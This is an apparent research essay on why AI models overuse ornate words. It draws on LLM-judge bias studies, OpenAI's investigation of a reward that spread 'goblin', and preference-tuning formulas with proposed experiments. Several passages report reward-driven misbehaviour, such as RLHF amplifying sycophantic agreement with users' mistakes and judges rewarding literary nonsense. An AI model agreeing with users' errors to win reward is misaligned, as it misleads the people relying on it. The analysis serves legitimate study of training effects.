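The judge graded the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities, while people did so on only two, elaboration and authenticity. Tutone and colleagues call this a strong bias, but on overall creativity the AI stories led by almost the same amount with both, 0.10 points with the judge and 0.11 with people. The judge's lead was significant because its grades hardly varied. The judge and people differed more clearly on novelty, where the judge's gap was nearly five times as large as people's, and on fluency,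 where it was three times as large. The scale ended at 5, which may have hidden some of the judge's preference for the AI stories.

Translation may partly explain why people seemed indifferent. The stories were available in English and Italian, and 91% of the participants were native Italian speakers. Anyone who read in Italian saw the human stories in a translation by Gemini 3 Pro, which may have made them sound more like the AI stories. These readers also couldn't have reacted to an English word like "tapestry". The human and AI stories also came from different prompts.

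None of the stories came from a Llama model, so the judge was not favoring its own writing. It seems to have favored something that AI-written stories share. That might include overused words, correct grammar or tidy endings, which Tutone and colleagues did not test separately.

People can also prefer AI-style prose. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained creative writers compete against three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons, but the 131 lay judges consistently preferred AI writing. Most raters are probably closer to the lay judges, so a model judge's preference for AI-style prose could reflect ordinary readers' taste.

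### Tests with literary-sounding nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether ornate language can raise a judge's grade even when it makes no sense. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), he began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to grade each version's literary quality out of 10. One of the most extreme versions included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

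Heilig tested versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and found that they consistently graded such nonsense higher, even when they used their reasoning features. The article gives no scores, so it does not show how large the effect was or how plain a text could be before the grades fell.

This result is the most direct sign that a model judge can reward elaborate vocabulary for its own sake. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that judges simply prefer predictable text, because the nonsense text is very unpredictable. But Heilig asked about literary quality, which encourages a judge to reward imagery and unusual words. The same model might grade "eschaton" very differently in a routine email. The nonsense text also differed from the original in nearly every way, whereas replacing "detailed" with "intricate" only swaps one familiar word for another.

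Publicity can affect model judges as well as people. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognize them. Researchers who test judges on "delve" should therefore keep their test pairs private until they finish.

### How a reward spread "goblin"

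The judges in these studies only graded text, and nobody trained a model on their preferences. OpenAI's investigation of "goblin" and "gremlin" traces a preference for those words from a reward to a model's output. OpenAI does not specify whether the reward came from a prompted judge or a trained reward model.

The investigation began after the release of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include the word in their checks. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not consider this alarming until the numbers rose further with GPT-5.4.

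The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with that personality as without it, partly because the personality's instructions called for playful language.

To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare how each reward scored reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with how it scored outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, favoring outputs with the words in 76.2% of datasets. That figure does not measure how many comparisons those outputs won or how much higher they scored.

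OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. Some of the model's outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could teach the habit to later models. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did.

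OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered training data that contained the creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI gave it an instruction in Codex to avoid mentioning goblins.

The evidence for this account is good because OpenAI could see the rewards and track the words during training, which outside researchers can't do. OpenAI did not report training a model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the clearest test of whether that reward was the cause.

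The case is evidence that an automatic reward can spread a word well beyond the setting developers designed the reward for, and that the word can persist after that setting is gone. It doesn't show that this happened with "intricate", because no one has identified a reward that favored that word, and OpenAI created the Nerdy reward long after the overuse of "delve" became known. The same audit would work for any word. If OpenAI still has the outputs and reward scores from training its 2023 models, it could check whether responses with "delve" or "intricate" scored higher than other responses to the same prompt.

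## Calculating how much overuse a small preference can produce

Instruct models use some words dozens of times as often as their base models do, but the best estimate of people's preference for such words is only 52.4%. Whether preference tuning could produce that much overuse from such a small preference depends mainly on the penalty strength, β. A standard formula gives the resulting overuse for a perfectly optimized model.

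### The tuned-model formula

Preference tuning tries to raise the average reward of a model's responses while keeping the model close to its starting point. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving response $y$ to a prompt and $\pi(y)$ is the tuned model's, training maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different.

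Take two versions of a response that differ in one word, A with "intricate" and B with "complex". Suppose training moves a tiny amount of probability from B to A. For each unit moved, the average reward rises by the reward gap, $\Delta = r(A) - r(B)$, and the penalty rises by

$$\beta \left[ \ln \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \ln \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)} \right]$$

Before training, both logarithms are zero, so the move costs nothing and any positive gap makes it worthwhile. As A gains probability and B loses it, each further move costs more. The best balance comes when the cost equals the gain. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

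$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Tuning therefore multiplies the odds of the favored version by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The same balance has to hold between any two responses, so the ideal tuned model multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives a full derivation.

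By the Bradley–Terry rule, $e^{\Delta}$ is the odds that a rater prefers A. The multiplier is those odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, tuning multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the raters' odds to the tenth power. *RLVF* (2024) derives the same power for a related tuning method and shows that values of β below 1 exaggerate the difference between preferred and rejected text.

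### What a 52.4% preference would produce

A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.096. The last column below assumes that the starting model uses "intricate" rather than "complex" in 1% of the places where either word would fit.

| β | Multiplier for the odds | Share of "intricate" after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% |
| 0.02 | about 120 | 55% |

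At β = 0.02, the odds rise about 120-fold, but the word's share of the places where it fits rises only 55-fold because a share cannot exceed 100%.

Small values of β are common. The experiments described below used 0.1 for direct preference optimization and started at 0.01 for reinforcement learning. Developers have a reason to choose small values, since *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that weakening the penalty generally improved two 7-billion-parameter models' scores on a standard test, up to a point. The final reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models, has no penalty at all, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). With β at zero, the formula sets no limit on amplification, but vocabulary should matter little in that stage because it rewards answers that a program can check.

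The multiplier is extremely sensitive to the preference, which Juzek and Ward's experiment did not measure precisely. The 95% interval around their 52.4% runs from 49.3% to 55.5%. At β = 0.1, use of the words would fall by about a quarter at the low end of the interval and rise ninefold at the high end. At β = 0.02, it would fall by three-quarters at the low end and rise about 60,000-fold at the high end.

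The 52.4% preference also comes from abstracts that differed in several words at once. If five words contributed equally, each would have a reward gap of about 0.019, which corresponds to a 50.5% preference. Each word's odds would then rise by a factor of only about 1.2 at β = 0.1, or 2.6 at β = 0.02. Confirming a 50.5% preference for a single word would take around 80,000 independent ratings.

### Working backward from the overuse

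The formula also gives the preference needed to produce a known amount of overuse. In Juzek and Ward's comparison, "nuanced" was 84 times as frequent in the instruct model's text as in the base model's. Producing that rise would take a reward gap of β ln 84, or about 4.43β.

| β | Reward gap needed | Preference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.43 | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 61% |
| 0.02 | 0.09 | 52.2% |

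The 84-fold figure apparently depends on a single occurrence of "nuanced" in the base model's text, but this hardly affects the calculation, because the formula uses the logarithm of that figure. If the base model had written the word three times, the preference needed at β = 0.1 would still be about 58%. GPT-4o uses "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and a preference of only about 62% would produce even that increase if its starting model had used the word as often as people do.

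A 61% preference for one word is large but possible. However, the preference measured in the pairs with "nuanced" was only 46.6%, which at β = 0.1 would cut the word's use to about a quarter. Even 53%, the top of the interval for those pairs, would produce only a threefold rise. If preference tuning did cause the 84-fold increase at that penalty, the original raters must have reacted to the word very differently than these pairs suggest, or the reward must have been higher for something that came with the word.

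An average preference can also hide larger preferences that depend on context. Suppose raters choose "intricate" over its plain alternative 60% of the time in descriptions of objects and 40% of the time in instructions. If the two contexts are equally common, the average preference is 50%. At β = 0.1, however, the odds of using the word rise 58-fold in descriptions and fall by the same factor in instructions. If the word was initially rare in both, its total use rises about 29-fold, because instructions had few uses to lose.

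This requires a reward model that can distinguish the contexts. Differences between raters wouldn't have the same effect, because if half the raters liked "intricate" and half disliked it by the same amount in every context, an ordinary reward model would learn the average and give the word no bonus.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The multiplier depends on the ratio of the reward scale to β. The calculations above assume the reward scale of the Bradley–Terry rule. If a developer multiplies every score by five before training, β = 0.1 acts like β = 0.02, and a 52.4% preference produces a 120-fold rise instead of a 2.6-fold one. A published value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reward scale. Direct preference optimization largely avoids this problem because it fits the labels without a separate reward model whose scores a developer could rescale.

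The reward model may also misrepresent the raters' preferences. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, for example, were far more tolerant of jargon than people were. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists, among the sources of error, reward models that cannot fit people's preferences and reward models that overfit their training data. Either problem could change the gap for "intricate" that goes into the formula.

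Rewards apply to whole responses, so a word can spread without earning anything itself. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any feature of a response. Their main interest is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. A feature becomes more common under ideal tuning if the starting model's responses with that feature have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than those without it. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.)

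Suppose a reward model gives a response the same score whether it uses "intricate" or "complex", but responses containing "intricate" score 0.2 points higher on average because they tend to be more thorough. If rewards vary equally within both groups, tuning at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a response containing "intricate" by $e^2$, or about 7, because the model learns to write more thorough responses. The relative odds of two responses that differ only in this word don't change. A word-swap test would therefore find no preference, even though the reward caused the overuse.

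Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect without training a model. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses increased agreement on prompts where agreeing responses scored higher and reduced it on the others.

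Running the same test on ornate words would be a first step that takes little compute. Researchers could sample 16 responses to each prompt, keep the best-scoring one, and compare how often "intricate" appears in the kept responses and in the full sample. Keeping one response in 16 can make a word at most 16 times as common, so the test could establish the direction of the effect but not reproduce an 84-fold rise.

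Finally, training usually stops before it reaches the ideal. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from experiments on formatting.

### Training a model on biased formatting

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) followed a preference from the training data to a reward model and then to the tuned model. They removed every response with the target formatting from a preference dataset, added a few pairs in which only the preferred response had bold text or a list, and trained reward models on the result. They then tested each reward model on 200 pairs that differed only in formatting.

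| Share of added pairs | Skew toward bold text | Skew toward lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is up to 7 points, so the smallest dose of bold text may have had no effect. But the same dose of lists, at most about 100 pairs, clearly had an effect.

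Zhang and colleagues used four of these reward models to tune Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the best and worst using direct preference optimization with β at 0.1. All four tuned versions used more bold text and more lists than the original, including the one tuned with the baseline reward model, whose training data contained neither. Preference tuning can therefore make a feature more common even when nothing in the preference data directly rewarded it.

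The increases were modest. They were published only as a graph, which shows bold text in roughly 40% to 65% of responses across the original and tuned models, so the odds of bold text rose about threefold at most. By the formula, a reward gap of only 0.1 would produce that increase at β = 0.1. Reward models that favored bold text as consistently as these probably gave it a much larger bonus, although a skew can't be converted into a gap. Real training therefore seems to have amplified the preference far less than ideal training would have.

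Zhang and colleagues found that methods that collect fresh responses during training increased bold text and lists more than ordinary direct preference optimization did. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B that used less of this formatting, and tested reinforcement learning and a three-round version of direct preference optimization. One round of the latter, on 20,000 prompts, had about as much effect as ordinary training on all 60,000.

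The three-round version also reset the starting point after each round, so the penalty no longer kept the model close to the original. Under the formula, each round multiplies the odds again. A 52.4% preference at β = 0.1 would raise the odds 2.6-fold in one round and about 18-fold in three, the same increase as one round with β a third as large.

Juzek and Ward cite this study as evidence that subtle differences in preference can produce substantial differences in a model's behavior, but every added pair favored the formatting, so the preference wasn't subtle. With labels that one-sided, a larger bonus always fits the data better, and only the limits of training stop it from growing. If raters instead choose the ornate version 52.4% of the time, the best-fitting gap stays at 0.096 however many pairs there are. The study shows that a small number of pairs can create a strong bias, but not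 what a weak preference spread over many pairs would do.

Words may also be harder to learn from than formatting, because almost any answer can have bold text or a list, whereas "intricate" suits only certain subjects. People's preference for formatting is probably stronger too. Zhang and colleagues examined about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and found bold text in 7.6% of preferred responses and 4.5% of rejected ones. If no pair had bold text in both responses, the response with bold text won about 63% of the pairs in which only one had it. Any overlap would make that figure higher. Longer responses and better models may account for some of this preference, but it is still a much clearer pattern for a reward model to learn than a 52.4% preference for a rare word.

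### What typicality bias does to synonyms

Typicality bias could also change how often a model uses "intricate". In *Verbalized Sampling*, a group led by a different Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, put their reward equation, with its bonus of $\alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$ for probable text, into the tuned-model formula. Writing $u(y)$ for a response's real usefulness and leaving out the noise gives

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y) \times e^{(u(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y))/\beta} \;=\; \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \times e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

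The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The bonus raises each original probability to the power $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$, which is greater than 1 whenever α is positive. Among equally useful responses, this shifts probability toward those that were already more probable.

Suppose the starting model is twice as likely to write "intricate carvings" as "complex carvings", and γ is 3. Tuning cubes the odds, from 2:1 to 8:1, so "intricate" goes from 67% of the choices to 89%. In a sentence about tax rules, the starting model might be twice as likely to write "complex" as "intricate". Cubing those odds reduces "intricate" from 33% to 11%.

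Typicality bias therefore favors an ornate word only where the starting model already prefers it. Elsewhere it makes the word less likely, and rare words usually have a more common alternative. If the model prefers "intricate" to the alternative by 2:1 in a tenth of the places where it fits, and prefers the alternative by 10:1 in the rest, cubing the odds reduces the total use of "intricate" by about 40%.

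This kind of sharpening also can't easily explain a very large rise. For a word to become 84 times as common, there must be places where it starts with at most 1/84 of the probability but is still the most likely option, which requires at least 84 options. No English word has that many close synonyms, but there may well be that many ways to begin the last sentence of an abstract. If "These findings underscore" was already the most likely beginning, sharpening could make the model use it almost every time. So the bias explains repeated phrases and sentences better than it explains one synonym displacing another.

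The estimated bias has an even smaller effect on single words. The group's α of 0.57 is for a per-token average, so at β = 0.1, the power γ for a single swap in a 150-token response is 1 + 0.57/(150 × 0.1), or about 1.04, which turns odds of 2:1 into 2.05:1. Inserting 0.57 into the formula without dividing by the response length would give γ = 6.7 and turn the same odds into about 100:1.

Whole responses are different because small differences add up over many tokens. If one response's log probability is higher than another's by 0.3 per token, the same bias raises the odds in its favor more than fivefold. Favorite words could spread as part of a generally predictable style.

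Variety can also fall without typicality bias. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that, under common settings such as a weak penalty, the model that best meets the training objective concentrates its probability on a narrow set of responses, so better optimization wouldn't prevent the loss of variety.

### The decisive training experiment

The most direct test would tune the same model several times on preference data that differ only in how often the preferred response contains the ornate word. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Juzek and Ward suggest that rebalancing preference datasets after collection might reduce overuse, and testing this would also test their explanation.

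Olmo 3 would be a good model to use because its developers have released versions from before and after preference tuning, which used about 260,000 pairs. Editors would mark places in the responses where either an ornate word or a plain one fits, such as "intricate" or "complex". A random draw would then determine which word is used. Each run would have the same number of ornate words and the same labels, and only the odds of an ornate word appearing in the preferred response would change.

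| Run | Ornate response preferred | Ideal multiplier for the odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 47.6% | 0.4 |
| Balanced | 50% | 1 |
| Weak preference | 52.4% | 2.6 |
| Moderate preference | 55% | 7.4 |
| Strong preference | 60% | 58 |

The percentages refer to pairs in which only one response has the ornate word. Distinguishing the weak preference from chance would require about 3,400 such pairs, or 1.3% of the total. Rewriting responses is better than deleting the pairs with ornate words, because deletion also removes other useful data. When Zhang and colleagues tried to remove formatting bias by deleting pairs, they lost 57% of them and got a worse reward model.

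The researchers would then give each tuned model the same new prompts and count the words in its answers. If the balanced run used "intricate" 10 times per million words, the weak-preference run should use it about 26 times. A million words from each would be just enough to distinguish them. Repeating each run with different random settings would show how much the counts vary by chance. A second set of runs at a smaller β would test whether amplification grows as the formula predicts.

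If "intricate" became more common even in the balanced run, something other than a preference for the word itself must have caused that part of the rise. If the word's frequency rose steadily with the imbalance, the experiment would show that a weak preference is enough to cause overuse. It couldn't show that the original raters had such a preference, since the researchers would have created the imbalance themselves.

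The nearest published experiment used preference training to reduce overuse rather than produce it. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to stop using words and phrases that it greatly overused in fiction. The most extreme was the name "Elara", which appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text. Each training pair contained an unfinished response, a rejected token that would begin an overused pattern, and an acceptable alternative. Direct preference optimization at β = 0.1 reduced the use of these patterns by 80% to 82%.

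This is good evidence that preference data about words can change a model's vocabulary, but the preference was again completely one-sided. By the formula, ideal training at the same β would achieve an 80% reduction if raters chose the alternative just 54% of the time. The training also lowered the model's writing quality by 6 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. Paech and colleagues got reductions of 83% to 92% with almost no loss of quality using their own method, which adjusts the unwanted tokens and their alternatives while holding the rest of the vocabulary nearly fixed.

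Removing the reward that favored "goblin" was closer to the proposed experiment, but OpenAI also filtered its training data. Even if later models used the word much less, it would be unclear which change was responsible.

Another difficulty is that a habit can spread through training data that are neutral about it, as the title of *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) indicates. The paper found that the rate at which Olmo 3 7B agreed with users' mistakes more than doubled during direct preference optimization. The model agreed less when trained only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 than when trained only on pairs built by a fixed rule. Word choice could spread in the same way. If the preferred responses come mostly from a model that often uses "underscore", training could pass on that habit through texts that never use the word. In the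 proposed experiment, all runs would share the same responses apart from the swapped words, so this influence would be the same in each.

A test on an open model could still miss what happened in commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) studied a Mandarin version of the "not X, but Y" construction in 12 open models from different training stages. Ten of them used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, below the human rate of 0.94, while the commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. If Olmo 3's preference tuning didn't make "intricate" more common, balancing its data could not show why ChatGPT overused the word. The researchers should count the words before and after Olmo 3's original tuning and choose ones whose use clearly rose.

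## What each result implies for the other explanations

Word-swapped pairs can show whether people favor ornate words and whether reward models do. Neither answer alone explains the overuse, because five explanations are still in play:

- Raters' taste: raters liked the words.
- Shortcut: only the reward model favored them.
- By-product: raters rewarded something that comes with the words, such as length or apparent thoroughness.
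- Sharpening: preference tuning reinforced the model's likeliest wordings.
- Earlier training: the words were already frequent before preference tuning.

| Result | Gains | Loses | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and reward models both favor the words | Raters' taste | Shortcut | Whether the words become more common during preference tuning or were already common before it |
| Only reward models favor them | Shortcut | Raters' taste | Whether the bonus disappears when a reward model learns from pairs with the ornate words assigned at random |
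| Only people favor them | Earlier training, if people who like the words wrote or chose the examples | Raters' taste acting through a reward model | Whether preferred responses in the training data contain the words more often than rejected ones |
| Neither favors them | Sharpening, earlier training | Raters' taste, shortcut | How often the model uses the words before and after preference tuning |
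| People favor the surrounding style but not the words | By-product | Raters' taste | Whether the words become more common when researchers keep only the highest-scoring of 16 responses |

Several of the explanations can be true together, so a result that favors one doesn't rule out the rest. Reward model scores are good evidence about how language models were trained only if the reward models resemble those that developers used. A reward model from 2025 may have learned from text that ChatGPT wrote, so a bonus for "intricate" in its scores would be weak evidence about training in 2022.

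If human raters favored the ornate words but the reward model did not, the raters' taste could still have reached the language model through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's contractors wrote example responses for InstructGPT as well as ranking the model's responses, and someone who likes "intricate" may also use it in their own writing.

### When people show no preference

A null result is weak evidence against a preference if the study was unlikely to detect one. The 500-person experiment proposed earlier would have an 84% chance of detecting a 52.4% preference, so it would produce a null result 16% of the time if that preference existed and 95% of the time if people were indifferent. A null result would therefore be about six times as likely under indifference as under that preference. Juzek and Ward's first experiment had only about a 22% chance of detecting such a preference, so its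 null result was only about 1.2 times as likely under indifference.

Even convincing evidence that raters don't prefer ornate words would not rule out preference tuning as a cause, because the reward model may have learned to treat such words as a sign of quality. Reward models penalize jargon far less than people do.

If tests find no preference for ornate words in either raters or reward models, the by-product explanation would still be possible. In that explanation, "underscore" spreads along with the thorough-sounding sentences that contain it.

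Some evidence suggests that the features of chatbot style arise together. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base and instruct models continue the same human-written passages. They averaged each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, then took the difference between the two averages and removed that component from the instruct model's activations while it wrote. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of texts that an AI detector flagged fell from 99.8% to about 27%. In a separate check on the same model, removing random components had almost no effect.

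The altered texts that Anand and colleagues examined were often more direct and less polished. If formal vocabulary belongs to the same component as polish, training that rewards polish could also promote words like "intricate". But the researchers did not count ornate words, and the method reduced detection by only about 6 points in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the two models whose training is best documented.

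Because sharpening only reinforces what the model already tended to write, it can increase a word's use even if raters and reward models don't prefer that word. Juzek and colleagues similarly interpret the plain words at the top of their 2026 ranking as a sign that models amplify wording already typical of scientific writing.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities with copies of a model from before and after preference tuning. At each place where either "intricate" or "complex" fits, they would record the odds that the model chooses "intricate". The tuned-model formula, with sharpening included, gives

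$$\ln(\text{odds after}) = \gamma \, \ln(\text{odds before}) + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

where Δ is the reward gap for the word and γ is the sharpening power. A bonus for the word, whether it comes from raters' taste or from a shortcut, multiplies the odds by the same factor everywhere (γ = 1 and Δ above zero). Sharpening alone raises the odds where "intricate" was the likelier choice and lowers them elsewhere (γ above 1 and Δ = 0). If the word is only a by-product, the odds at a given place stay the same, but the model writes more sentences in which the word fits.

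A bonus that multiplies the odds of "intricate" by 2.6 would turn starting odds of 2 to 1 into 5.2 to 1, and 1 to 10 into about 1 to 4. Sharpening with γ = 3 would turn the same starting odds into 8 to 1 and 1 to 1,000. The test would therefore be most informative where "intricate" was initially unlikely.

Real results would match these patterns only roughly, and the effect of raters' preferences could be mistaken for sharpening. If raters like "intricate" most where it already fits best, their preference would raise its odds more in those places, as sharpening would. Scoring the same places with the reward model would reveal this, because the word's bonus would vary from place to place.

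### When people do favor the words

Juzek and Ward (2025) conclude that human feedback at least partly causes the overuse, because people preferred texts with many of the words that Llama's instruct version had added. Even if that preference is real, they have not established that the words became more common during preference tuning, which their conclusion requires.

Suppose a base model uses "intricate" once per million words, then 40 times after supervised fine-tuning and 50 times after preference tuning. Supervised fine-tuning would have multiplied its use by 40 and preference tuning by only 1.25. Human feedback would therefore have contributed very little to the increase, even if raters do prefer the word.

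The overuse could also have caused the preference. Participants in a 2025 study had probably read a lot of AI-written text, and wording can become more appealing as it becomes familiar. Juzek and colleagues cite research in which speakers adopted wording they had recently encountered, including wording from computers and robots. That research concerns what people say, not what they prefer, but it makes this explanation plausible. Ratings collected before ChatGPT's release would avoid the problem.

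Positive results from both people and reward models would show that two of the four links in the causal chain can hold. To establish the cause, researchers would still have to change the preference data and find that the language model's vocabulary changed as a result.

### The Llama 2 comparison

Juzek and Ward made an early attempt to find where in training the overuse begins. In 2024 they gave 10,000 human-written abstracts and ChatGPT-3.5's rewrites of them to the base and chat (instruct) versions of Llama 2. They measured per-word entropy, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model.

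| Abstracts | Llama 2, base | Llama 2, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The base version of Llama 2 predicted human and ChatGPT abstracts about equally well. Meta's later training, which produced the chat version, improved prediction of both, but more so for ChatGPT's abstracts, even though another company made ChatGPT. With the chat version, ChatGPT's abstracts scored 0.165 lower on unpredictability than the human ones. Both versions have the same architecture, so Juzek and Ward reasonably conclude that architecture is probably not the main cause of the overuse and that the later training might be.

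Comparing a base model with its instruct version cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference tuning. Separating them would require a copy of the model saved between the two stages.

The entropy result also can't separate the effect of the overused words from that of everything else typical of ChatGPT's prose, as Juzek and Ward acknowledge. Their word counts suggest that these words explain very little of the difference in entropy. The 21 listed words make up about 0.11% of ChatGPT's abstracts, or one word in 900. To produce the whole difference of 0.165 per word, each occurrence would have to lower an abstract's total entropy by about 150, which is more than the average abstract's total (about 133). If each occurrence lowered it by 10, which would be a very large effect, the words would explain about 7% of the difference. Sentence patterns, transitions and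 the order of information probably account for most of the rest.

Entropy is also badly suited to detecting single words. In its standard form, it measures how uncertain a model is about the next word before that word is chosen, so its value at that point is the same whether the next word is "delves" or "explores". The choice affects entropy only if it makes the following words easier or harder to predict.

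Juzek and Ward repeated the comparison with newer models and found a smaller effect in the same direction. Relative to human abstracts, ChatGPT's were more predictable for the chat version of each model than for the base version, by 0.182 for Llama 2, 0.075 for Llama 3 and 0.062 for Llama 3.1. Juzek and Ward report no margins of error.

### Which stage adds the words

Open models make it possible to compare word use between training stages. The Allen Institute for AI has released copies of its OLMo and Tülu models from after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization and after a final round of reinforcement learning. However, no one appears to have published a count of "delve", "intricate" or similar words across these copies. Ming and colleagues included OLMo-2 in their comparison but used only its base and final instruct versions. The nearest published counts cover other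 expressions, and they don't all suggest that the same stage is responsible.

The most complete evidence comes from *Not X, but When*, which studies the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y". The construction became more frequent during supervised fine-tuning in all five model families tested. Its frequency rose further during direct preference optimization in Tülu 3 and OLMo-2, the two families with checkpoints from that stage.

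The preference data could explain the second increase. In Tülu 3's data, preferred responses were 14.7% more likely than rejected ones to contain the construction, and in OLMo-2's they were 26.5% more likely. When only one response in a pair contained it, that response was preferred about 53% of the time in Tülu 3's data and 56% in OLMo-2's. These two percentages assume that no pair had the construction in both responses, and they would be higher if some did. The preference for this construction is therefore at least as strong as the one Juzek and Ward reported for words.

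Some reward models also favored the "not X, but Y" construction. The researchers reordered sentences that used it to "Y, not X" and kept the pairs that a language model had rated equal in quality. Three of the five reward models chose the original order in 73% to 78% of these pairs, excluding ties. On the larger set of sentences that didn't need the construction, the fourth model preferred it less strongly and the fifth preferred the reordered version.

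This is close to the result in the table's first row, except that nobody asked people to compare the versions. Such a result is not enough to establish the cause, because the construction was already becoming more common before preference tuning began. *Not X, but When* therefore describes its evidence as observational and calls for controlled retraining. Most of these open models also used the construction less than people do, so it may have spread differently in them than in commercial models.

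The ornate English word "serendipity" showed a different pattern. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to pick any word, and they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh then made the same request about 200 times to each copy of Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Training stage | Share of answers that were "serendipity" |
|---|---|
| Base | 0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14% |
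| After direct preference optimization | 7% |
| After the final reinforcement learning | 2% |

Here supervised fine-tuning added the word and the later stages mostly removed it. However, answering a request for a single word is very different from writing an abstract. The smaller Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models also did not give this answer at any stage.

Parikh also searched the training data for "serendipity". It appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, so counting words would not have predicted its rise. In some of those examples, a model uses a made-up tool that returns random words, and the tool returned "serendipity" most often, 21 times. The model may have learned to give the word as an answer from these examples, but Parikh did not test this by retraining the model without them.

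For other requests, such as naming a tree, the base models already leaned toward the usual answers. When Parikh compared the probabilities that each base model gave to the most popular answers from the 105 models, the most popular answer ranked first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In the large Olmo model, supervised fine-tuning left this figure at 68% but raised the most popular answer's average share of the probability from 44% to 58%. A model's existing tendencies can therefore become stronger before preference tuning starts.

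*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) leaves open whether supervised fine-tuning creates such leanings or only reveals them. It finds that responses to the same prompt are already very similar after that stage and that later stages make them only slightly more similar. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) finds a larger role for preference tuning in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The average distance in meaning between the two models' responses fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after direct preference optimization, then only to 0.164 after the final stage. The responses also came to share more wording.

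Model size may affect whether supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization narrows a model's word choice more. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor of OLMo-2's stories, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and preference optimization by 20.5%. Preference optimization had the larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter model, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

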